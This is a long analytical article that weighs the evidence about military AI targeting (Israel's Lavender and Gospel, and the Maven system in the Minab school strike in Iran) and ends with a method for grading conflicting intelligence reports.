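Many of the insiders who have described Israel's targeting software spoke to Yuval Abraham, a reporter for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. His first long report, *A mass assassination factory*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. An extract in Longreads (2023) describes the Gospel as able to generate targets "almost automatically", far faster than was previously possible. The title comes from a former intelligence officer and conveys his opinion of the system better than how it works.

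Israel has never hidden how quickly its military can generate targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, boasted that year that a system producing 100 targets a day had replaced a process that produced 50 a year in Gaza. He added that Israel attacked about half of those targets. That is the closest thing to a public rejection rate, although officers may have passed over the rest for lack of time or aircraft. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found that media and military sources agreed on the gain in speed.

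The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) says that was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily pace had roughly tripled. The total doesn't show how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

### What six officers said about Lavender

Lavender marks people as targets, whereas the Gospel proposes buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Abraham's second report, rests on testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI targeting. They said the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained to recognise militants' characteristics using data on known members of Hamas and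 Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, since the groups' armed wings have no women. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. The air force could then bomb the house if expected civilian deaths were within the limit, which one source put at 15 and another at 20.

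Other outlets repeated three of the report's numbers widely, and the support for each is different.

Four of the six officers said the software had marked 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the report calls B., described this figure as a peak, because the total depended on the minimum rating the army set. When targets ran short, he said, officers attacked at a lower threshold. At times the army defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software flagged police and civil defence workers. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked.

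Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The resulting 10 percent error rate measures precision, so it doesn't cover the militants whom Lavender missed.

A sample of that size keeps the margin of error to a few points. The definition of "affiliated" is a bigger problem. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he considered civilians. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked. The 10 percent error rate also doesn't show that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of 37,000 people, because the rate was measured at one threshold and the software may have reached that total at a lower one.

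The check also covered only the first step, Lavender's classification of a man as a target. B. said most of the mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The air force could then bomb whoever was carrying the phone, even if the classification was correct.

The figure of 20 seconds for review comes only from B., who was describing his own work. He listened for whether the target had a man's voice. Other sources also described the male-or-female check, so the claim that review was cursory is better supported than the 20-second figure. B. added that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole decision.

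The officers' more important disagreement is about when all this happened. One said that a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs. Another, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the mass bombing ended at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, and Lavender contributed to far fewer deaths than the report suggests. The two may have worked in different units and seen different parts of the campaign. A dated log of strikes would resolve the disagreement.

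### "Simply a database"

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report. In its reply to the Guardian, which had published the same officers' accounts, the IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of terrorist organisations. It added that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. According to IDF directives, analysts must examine each target independently.

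Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. A list of people with a rating beside each name is a database, and B. himself spoke of "potential" targets. The IDF also described its directives, while the officers described what they did, and soldiers under pressure may not follow directives. A longer IDF statement on its data tools has the same limitation. It says that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it, but neither requirement sets a minimum time.

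The accounts conflict over prediction. The IDF denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in 2023 the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that did something very similar. +972 obtained footage and slides. The officer, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", said the software found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and that Israel had first used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. His staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, though people made the final decisions.

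Unit 8200's commander had described a similar "target machine" in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. His examples of incriminating signs included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

Both officers had reasons to boast, and by April 2024 the IDF had strong legal reasons to play down the software. The lecture is still the better evidence that such software existed, because the colonel explained how it worked a year before anyone outside asked about Lavender. But the lecture doesn't show how officers used the software after October 2023.

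In a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the IDF also claimed that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate. The military would need some measure of accuracy to know this, but it has not published one.

### Which claims have held up

| Claim | Evidence beyond the first anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| **Both sides accept** | |
| Software helps Israel produce targets faster | Kochavi's boast and the IDF's own publications |
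| Lavender exists and holds data on suspected militants | The IDF's reply to the Guardian |
| A person approves each strike | The IDF's statements; the officers dispute only how much the approval meant |
| **Other evidence supports** | |
| Israel built software that rates people by their likeness to militants | The 2023 lecture and its slides |
| The military loosened its limits on civilian deaths after 7 October 2023 | A New York Times investigation in December 2024, based on interviews and military records |
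| Israel dropped many unguided bombs | A US intelligence estimate of about 45 percent of air-dropped munitions, reported by CNN |
| **Still rests on anonymous testimony** | |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people | None |
| The army measured an error rate of 10 percent | None |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | None |
| Officers adopted Lavender's lists without independent checks | None that settles it |

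The New York Times found that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The IDF responded that its rules may require higher-level approval when expected harm passes certain thresholds, but do not generally set an acceptable number of deaths. The two sides may be describing nearly the same rule. An officer who can put up to 20 civilians at risk without higher-level approval could easily treat 20 as an allowance, even if the lawyers didn't intend it as one.

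Physical evidence supports parts of some accounts. One source said the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to assassinate a Hamas commander, Ayman Nofal, in Al-Bureij refugee camp. Satellite images and video show that the strike destroyed several large apartment buildings, but they can't confirm how many deaths the army had approved beforehand.

Nobody has established how many people died because of Lavender. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI. By his account, two days into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had not struck 5,000 targets, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. This supports the argument that a shortage of targets was limiting the bombing. But Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and told the army to bring down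 buildings, so Israel might have bombed as heavily without the software.

### The film NAZA

Abraham and Rachel Szor later interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026. Its title, *NAZA*, is the army's acronym for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) quotes an officer who called the result "mass killing on an industrial scale".

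The directors explain in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier investigations, so not all of its witnesses are new. Adding the seven sources of the 2023 report, the six of the 2024 report and the 24 in the film would give 37 people, but the true number could be as low as 24 because the same people may appear more than once. Similarly, +972 had shared its sources' accounts of Lavender with the Guardian in 2024, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two outlets' stories did not independently confirm each other.

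On 11 September the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the speakers had served in the military. By 1 October, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), it was calling them junior intelligence personnel whose testimony nobody had corroborated. The second objection largely concedes that they had served, but it is stronger because a junior analyst may never see the lawyers and commanders who decide later.

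The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some of the speakers had taken part in several stages, including final approval. It said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources (i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA*, 2026). These checks make it much less likely that the speakers are impostors. How far they support any particular claim depends on what the documents cover. For example, a classified rulebook could confirm a limit on civilian deaths without showing how long officers spent on each name.

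Some of the denials also don't address the main allegation. The IDF says AI tools have never selected targets autonomously, but the officers' complaint in 2024 was that people approved the software's choices after barely checking them. The IDF also denies authorising any strike that it expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, which leaves the claim of 300 at Al-Bureij unanswered. The military has not released figures on how often officers overrode the software, which would be the most useful data.

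### The Microsoft leak

Another leak about Israeli intelligence came much closer to being confirmed. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They had internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents indicated that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Sources from the unit said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes.

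The IDF responded that Microsoft had not been working with it to store or process data. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it opened a new review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

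Smith's statement confirmed the parts of the story that Microsoft could check in its own business records. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data, so it did not confirm that the files were phone calls, and it could not confirm that they had helped anyone choose a target. Those claims still depended on the documents and sources behind the original story.

Microsoft's admission is convincing because it embarrassed the company and contradicted a customer. Microsoft had something to gain, since employees had been protesting against its work for Israel, but it is unlikely to have invented evidence against itself. Reporters were also lucky that a second organisation held relevant records. In the Lavender case, only the military, which disputes the story, is known to have the ratings and approval logs.

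### Who leaks, and what they leave out

In *+972 and Local Call*, an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham describes two kinds of source. Some believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with what they did and simply talk. The second kind is especially valuable because they have little reason to make the system look bad. B. partly fits this second group. He said he trusted the statistical approach more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend, yet he still described his own review as a stamp of approval. But he also said he spoke partly because he thought the bombing would endanger Israelis in the long run.

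Insiders who are proud of their work can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much their unit's software mattered. Screen Daily reports that some of the film's interviewees spoke with "a certain pride" about what they had learned in a sensitive unit.

Even if every source is honest, leaks can give a false idea of how common something is. Officers who saw a targeting system cause a serious wrong are more likely to talk to a reporter, because an officer who merely rejected a bad recommendation has little reason to risk prison. Suppose 1,000 officers use the system and 50 of them see it cause a serious wrong. If one in ten of those 50 talks to a reporter, and one in 200 of the rest does, the reporter will hear from about ten officers. About half of them will have seen a serious wrong, compared with 5 percent of all officers.

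Arab News' *The IDF whistleblower testimonies appearing to confirm claims of Israeli war crimes* quotes one critic of another film of Israeli soldiers' testimony, who complained that the makers had hand-picked the accounts and could not show that the problems were systemic. This is a good objection to claims about how often something happened. It is weaker against claims about rules, because an officer who saw an order can report it accurately even if he is unusual in wanting to. Abraham says that much of his work focuses on such rules. Selection is therefore less of a problem for the claim that the army set a limit of 20 civilians than for B.'s remark that mistakes with phones "happened often".

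The danger of speaking out makes selection bias worse. *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that Netanyahu ordered an investigation of the soldiers in *NAZA* in October 2026. Such risk makes people less likely to speak just for attention, but it also deters those with mild doubts, who might have given a more ordinary picture.

Israeli reporters also face a military censor. In 2023 the censor blocked 613 articles and altered more than 2,700, and GIJN reports that both figures more than doubled in 2024. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said his staff don't investigate some subjects because they know they couldn't publish the results. Journalists' interest in abuses and the censor's interest in secrets both distort the public record, so readers learn about some terrible strikes in detail but may learn almost nothing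 about technical flaws that an enemy could exploit.

Senior officials leak too, often to defend a decision. Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, then the IDF's top lawyer, released a video of soldiers allegedly abusing a Palestinian detainee. According to a broadcast carried by the American station WEDU, she said she wanted the public to understand how serious the charges were. Her successor withdrew the charges in March 2026 (Shany and Cohen, 2026, *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case*). Tomer-Yerushalmi's motive helps explain why the public saw this recording and not others. Investigators can still examine the video, which they cannot do with B.'s memory of his 20 seconds.

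## Press reports of AI's part in a strike

When a strike kills civilians, reporters ask whether AI was responsible. They can rarely see the software's logs, so they rely on officials who usually won't give their names. "AI was responsible" can also mean at least four different things.

| Meaning | Example | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposed the target | A program puts forward a building that nobody had listed | The target's history, back to its first entry |
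| The software ranked the target | The building was already on a long list, and the program moved it near the top | The order of the list before and after the program ran |
| The software failed to flag an error | The program had pictures of a playground and gave no warning | The data the program could search, and any request to check the site |
| The software shortened human review | Officers had minutes for a list that once took hours, or trusted the program and didn't look | The time of each approval, and the officers' testimony |

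None of these four means that the software gave the order, and several can be true of the same strike. For example, an analyst could enter a wrong label, a program could rank the mislabelled building highly, and an officer could approve it in seconds. The four also differ in whether the strike would have happened without the software. If a program proposed a target that nobody had listed, the strike probably wouldn't have happened without it. If it only failed to give a warning, the strike would have gone ahead anyway, unless people had skipped their own checks because they expected the program to warn them.

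### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the strike to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The school stood beside or within a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

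Reporters have since published at least four explanations: an AI program flagged the school, the military used old data, people and not AI were to blame, and officers relied too much on Maven. These seem to contradict one another mostly because "responsible" can mean different things.

### Early suspicion of Claude

Much of the early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, traces this to reports that US forces had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reports that Claude was the first AI tool on the government's classified networks. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude, the White House named the company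 a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for firms from rival countries, such as Huawei. These events made Claude the best-known AI in the US military, but they weren't evidence that it had anything to do with the school strike.

A more specific claim appeared on 6 March in This Week in Worcester, a local news outlet. According to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, the outlet reported that investigators' findings suggested an AI program had flagged the school's position from old, archived intelligence. Better-sourced reports soon supported the claim about old intelligence but did not confirm the claim about AI. The report's being right about the intelligence doesn't make it reliable about AI.

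Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran campaign conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Albergotti, Claude scanned and summarised documents, and the Maven Smart System drew on the results. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets.

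Albergotti's version is more believable. It describes a specific task that language models do well, and it fits Katrina Manson's report that Claude sped up the work surrounding decisions. The Decoder attributes its claim only to earlier reports, and its figure may be another count of strikes mistaken for a count of suggestions. A summary could still do harm. If Claude had condensed an old file on the compound, it would probably have repeated the file's mistake, but nobody has reported that this happened.

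Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact. If so, other language models could probably do what Claude did. But Palantir sells the platform that Claude was part of, so Sankar has an interest in showing customers that it doesn't depend on one supplier. His statement also doesn't establish what Claude did in February.

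### Outdated data

On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. Other newsrooms soon found their own sources. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR, cites one US official who was not authorised to speak. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

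These reports support the claim that the data was wrong, but they don't rule out that AI played a part. If an old record lists a school as a naval base, a program that uses the record is as likely as an officer to misidentify the school.

"Outdated" is also an incomplete explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances were visible at the site by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Pictures from 2019 should have shown both. If the reported age is right, the label in the database was more out of date than the pictures, and the people who reviewed the site either missed the changes or didn't understand what they meant.

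### "Humans, not AI"

In his article of 18 March, Albergotti went further and cleared AI of blame. He argued that the compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades. People had therefore put it there and had failed to notice the new walls and entrance or to record public information about the school. Reuters even found the school in Iranian business listings.

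This is a good argument against the claim that software proposed the target, but a much weaker one against the other three claims. Albergotti writes in the same article that Maven can suggest targets and help staff to prioritize them, so it could have raised the compound's priority. He also describes a check that might have caught the mistake, in which computer vision compares satellite images from different dates. Military experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this check, so his statement that AI would have been unlikely to make the error is a guess about software that may not have been used.

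The article's sources are former military officials and "people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign". It doesn't claim that any of them had seen the investigators' evidence, and much of it describes what would normally happen before a strike. The only source it quotes by name is Jack Shanahan, who first led Project Maven. He warned that people could become "overly reliant on machine outputs", and did not say that AI was blameless. Bloomberg's sources later said that this over-reliance had happened.

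*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, April 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion but uses "blame" in a moral sense. Crootof cites earlier disasters, including a 2015 US strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. These cases show that a military can make terrible targeting mistakes without today's software, but they aren't evidence of what happened in Minab. The moral argument doesn't depend on what happened there, because the Pentagon would be responsible for relying on a bad recommendation even if Maven had made it.

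### The analyst's note

At the end of June, a more detailed account of the bad data appeared in a Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder summarises. According to the report, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

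The problem was much larger than one note. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Shanahan told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

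The Decoder's headline puts the military's use of AI to pick targets next to the military's failure to see the note, so readers could easily assume that the AI missed it. But the report suggests that Maven had no access to the analyst's tool. If so, the note doesn't support the charge that AI failed to flag the error. On this account, the commanders couldn't read the note either. There is much better support for the charge that somebody should have connected Maven to the tool.

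*Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the news aggregator Drudge Retort, describes the sources as "people familiar with the matter". The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but also mentions that the DIA had replied to a query from Bloomberg, so the newspaper may have reprinted a Bloomberg story. If it did, the June and September accounts came from the same newsroom and shouldn't count as two separate investigations.

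### Overreliance on Maven

Bloomberg's September investigation drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

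Bloomberg's sources thus blamed AI in two of the four senses, ranking and shortened review. The site was already in the records under the wrong label, so Maven more likely selected it from them than discovered it, though "recommended" might suggest discovery. Shortened review is the more serious charge because a careful reviewer might have caught the mistake, whoever had made it. Both charges could be true even if Maven handled the false record exactly as its designers intended.

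The same investigation gave a reason unrelated to software, which was that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The published account doesn't show which change would have saved the school. A specialist might have found it in a few minutes through an internet search, but an officer might have trusted the database even with hours to check.

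Palantir had taken credit for the campaign long before this. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Sankar used the words "really driven" when he predicted in March how people would remember the campaign. "Driven" is as vague as "responsible". His claim makes Bloomberg's account more plausible if he meant that Maven chose or ranked many of the targets, but it has little bearing on why this building was on the list if he meant that Maven moved data faster.

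### Where the accounts conflict

Albergotti and Bloomberg agree more than their headlines suggest. In both accounts, people created and kept the false record, and software did not order the attack. Albergotti's headline wrongly presents people and AI as alternative causes. If officers approved a target because they trusted Maven too much, both the officers and Maven contributed to the strike.

The accounts seem to conflict over what people did in the last days before the strike. Albergotti's sources expected people to have reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours beforehand, while Bloomberg's said staff relied too heavily on the software. The June report doesn't resolve this. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but it was unclear whether it had used an optional procedure that checks the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to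 skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its sources were involved in reviewing this strike, while the former officials described good practice.

In October David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not reporting the inquiry's findings. He is very probably right, and his statement is compatible with every account above, because a person can take 20 seconds or two hours to make the final decision about a target that software proposed, ranked or failed to flag as doubtful.

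### How headlines and a monitor blamed AI

Some accounts turned a possible or partial cause into the whole explanation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), published on 13 March, states that Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack" on the school. The Pentagon was then still investigating whether Maven had played any part, Democracy Now! reported that month. The entry justifies its label by citing an article about the military's use of AI in a war that killed many civilians. That article is evidence that the military used AI in the war, but not that AI contributed to this strike.

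A second entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), followed in April and linked the school to "over 1,000 strike options" that Maven had generated. Both entries carry a notice not to report them as the OECD's official views. A writer who cites "the OECD" for the claim omits both that notice and the label "AI generated".

Bloomberg's sources later said something close to what the monitor had published in March. The March entry still isn't good evidence, because nothing it cited established the link. The AI Incident Database, whose entry on Minab has a named editor, handled the same uncertainty better. It lists Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems, so readers can see that their involvement has been claimed but not proved.

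Some headlines about Bloomberg's investigation also distorted its findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) makes two errors that the article itself corrects. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything, because the findings came from officials describing an unreleased review. Those officials also gave AI as only one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. On the French site Developpez.com, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, although the article's own summary says only that excessive use of Maven had "contributed".

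### The February 2024 strikes in Iraq

The US military has had trouble supporting its own claims about AI for an individual strike. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's technology chief, credited Maven with helping to identify targets on the night in February 2024 when US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. But the command could not tell Airwars whether Maven had helped identify the target in the strike on a parked car that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

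Moore was using the first meaning, that software had proposed or at least found targets, and she applied it to a whole night of strikes. Her statement would be true even if Maven had found only one rocket launcher among the 85 targets. Airwars, however, was asking about one car. An official can credit AI for a campaign without recording which strikes it helped with, but without that record nobody can show whether it contributed to a particular death.

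If Bloomberg's sources are right, investigators established more about Minab, since they could say that Maven had recommended this particular site. The software may keep better logs than it did in 2024, or investigators may be able to trace the origin of a target when they spend months on one strike, which the military rarely does.

### The unpublished inquiry

The best evidence about Minab is probably in a report that the Pentagon had not released by 23 October 2026. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, an American television station. On 19 May the head of the command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*,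 2026).

An official told KEYT's source that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The June account of the databases makes this explanation plausible. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) repeated the story. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for a release date by 26 October, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced one.

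An election would give officials a reason to delay any report that found the United States at fault, so the delay doesn't suggest that this one blames AI. Central Command's own changes are slightly more informative. By September it had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Commanders apparently believed that software could have caught the error, or at least could catch similar ones in future. An automated check against public maps might well find a school, but it could also give officers another reason not to check for themselves.

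### Unnamed sources and the Pentagon's press rules

Nearly everything the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed sources. In this case they were more accurate than some of the officials who spoke openly. WRTV reports that Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible. On 10 March Hegseth alleged that attacks were coming from schools in Iran. A day later, unnamed officials told reporters that the United States was at fault, and the UN mission has since supported that finding. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

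Anonymity makes it much harder to allow for a source's motives. An officer at Central Command would benefit if the blame fell on the DIA's data, a DIA analyst if it fell on officers who trusted Maven, and a former member of the civilian-harm team if it fell on the cuts. "A person familiar with the matter" could describe any of the three. Reporters could help readers without exposing anyone by saying whether a source had read the findings, taken part in the strike or only knew how such strikes usually work. Bloomberg and Semafor both gave some of this information, so readers can weigh their accounts against each other.

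The Pentagon has also made it harder for reporters to find and question such people. Under rules it introduced in October 2025, journalists could lose their passes for seeking information that officials had not authorised for release. Most major news organisations refused to sign the rules and gave up their passes. The Pentagon later required reporters to have an escort anywhere in the building. A judge found that the escort policy, as it applied to New York Times journalists, probably violated constitutional protections for the press, according to Scripps News' *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026). But in July an appeals court voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep enforcing the policy, CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* reports. The court only paused a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *Split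 DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule*, and did not finally decide whether the policy was lawful.

These rules did not stop the leaks about Minab, all of which came after October 2025. Officials can still phone reporters when no escort is present. The greater loss is probably the routine conversations in which a reporter could ask a targeting officer what it means for Maven to "recommend" a site, and whether anyone had already put that site on the list.

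## How to weigh conflicting accounts

On Minab, readers had to choose between unnamed officials, retired officers and a database entry written by AI. Most claims about military AI come with a similar mixture of sources. A fixed procedure can't turn weak evidence into strong evidence, but it can stop a reader from counting one source several times, or from trusting a claim only because many people repeat it. It has four steps:

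1. Write down the exact claim and its stage.
2. Trace each report to the person, document or object it came from.
3. Grade the source and the information separately.
4. Estimate how probable the claim was beforehand, and revise that estimate with each new piece of evidence.

### The claim and where each report came from

The claim "this drone selects its own targets" is too vague to check. It could mean that the drone can do this, that soldiers have a version that does, or that one did so on a particular night. A better version is "soldiers have a version of this drone that can search for a target after launch and attack it without a further command". That claim belongs to the fielded stage. It is false if the software only holds a lock on a target that a pilot marked, but it can be true even if no drone has yet attacked this way. It also needs a date, because developers can add or remove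 the function in an update.

The reader then notes, for each report, who made the original observation and how the news reached the writer. An article about the drone may come from a reporter who watched a trial or from one who read the company's brochure. Reports with a common origin often share an odd phrase, a mistake or a figure rounded the same way. For example, the figures of 20 and 2,000 people in accounts of Maven probably all come from one series of army exercises.

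### The NATO grading scale

Intelligence officers have a standard way to record how much they trust a report. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number, so a plausible report from a usually reliable source is rated B2.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
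| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The number depends on how well this report fits everything else the officer knows. F and 6 mean that the officer lacks the information to judge, so they are not the worst grades. Outsiders are usually in the same position when a newspaper quotes an unnamed official.

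Officers keep the grades apart because a source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. A careful general may pass on a false success rate that he heard from his staff. A company that habitually oversells its products may truthfully announce that it has delivered eight trucks. If photographs taken by others show all eight, the report deserves a D1. A single combined grade would hide whether the officer doubted the source or the claim, so her colleagues would not know whether to look for a better source or for more evidence.

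Separate grades also make it easier to notice when an opinion of the claim has affected an opinion of the source. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, a CIA analyst when he worked on the subject, gives an example from 1962, when Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. He suggests that analysts who doubted the refugees may have done so because they thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish.

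### How consistently officers use the scale

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested the US Army's version of the scale on 37 captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course. He asked them how likely a report with each grade was to be true. They agreed closely on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. Their answers ranged from 40 to 80 percent for a "fairly reliable" source (C) and from 15 to 70 percent for a "not usually reliable" source (D), so one captain could give a D source better odds than another gave a C source. The true spread may be wider, since Samet had excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent.

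The captains also had trouble grading the source and the information separately. About three-quarters treated the two grades as linked, so that if they knew a source was a B, they expected the information to be a 2. Officers in the field had done much the same in an earlier Army exercise that Samet describes, where 74 percent of all the ratings were B2, one of 36 possible combinations. Users learn very little from the ratings if most of them are identical. In another early study, students on an intelligence course differed from their school's answer about 15 percent of the time on the source and 49 percent on the information. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

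When the two grades conflicted, Samet's captains gave more weight to the information's grade. Lowering the source's grade by two levels affected them about as much as lowering the information's grade by one. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) builds on findings of this kind, which it says contradict intelligence doctrine. It proposes a method that starts from the credibility of the information and then adjusts for the reliability of the source. This order is sensible because a source's record is only indirect evidence about the current report. But the captains' preference may not be universal. In later experiments, Canadian and British analysts who saw the codes without any reports mostly gave the two grades similar weight.

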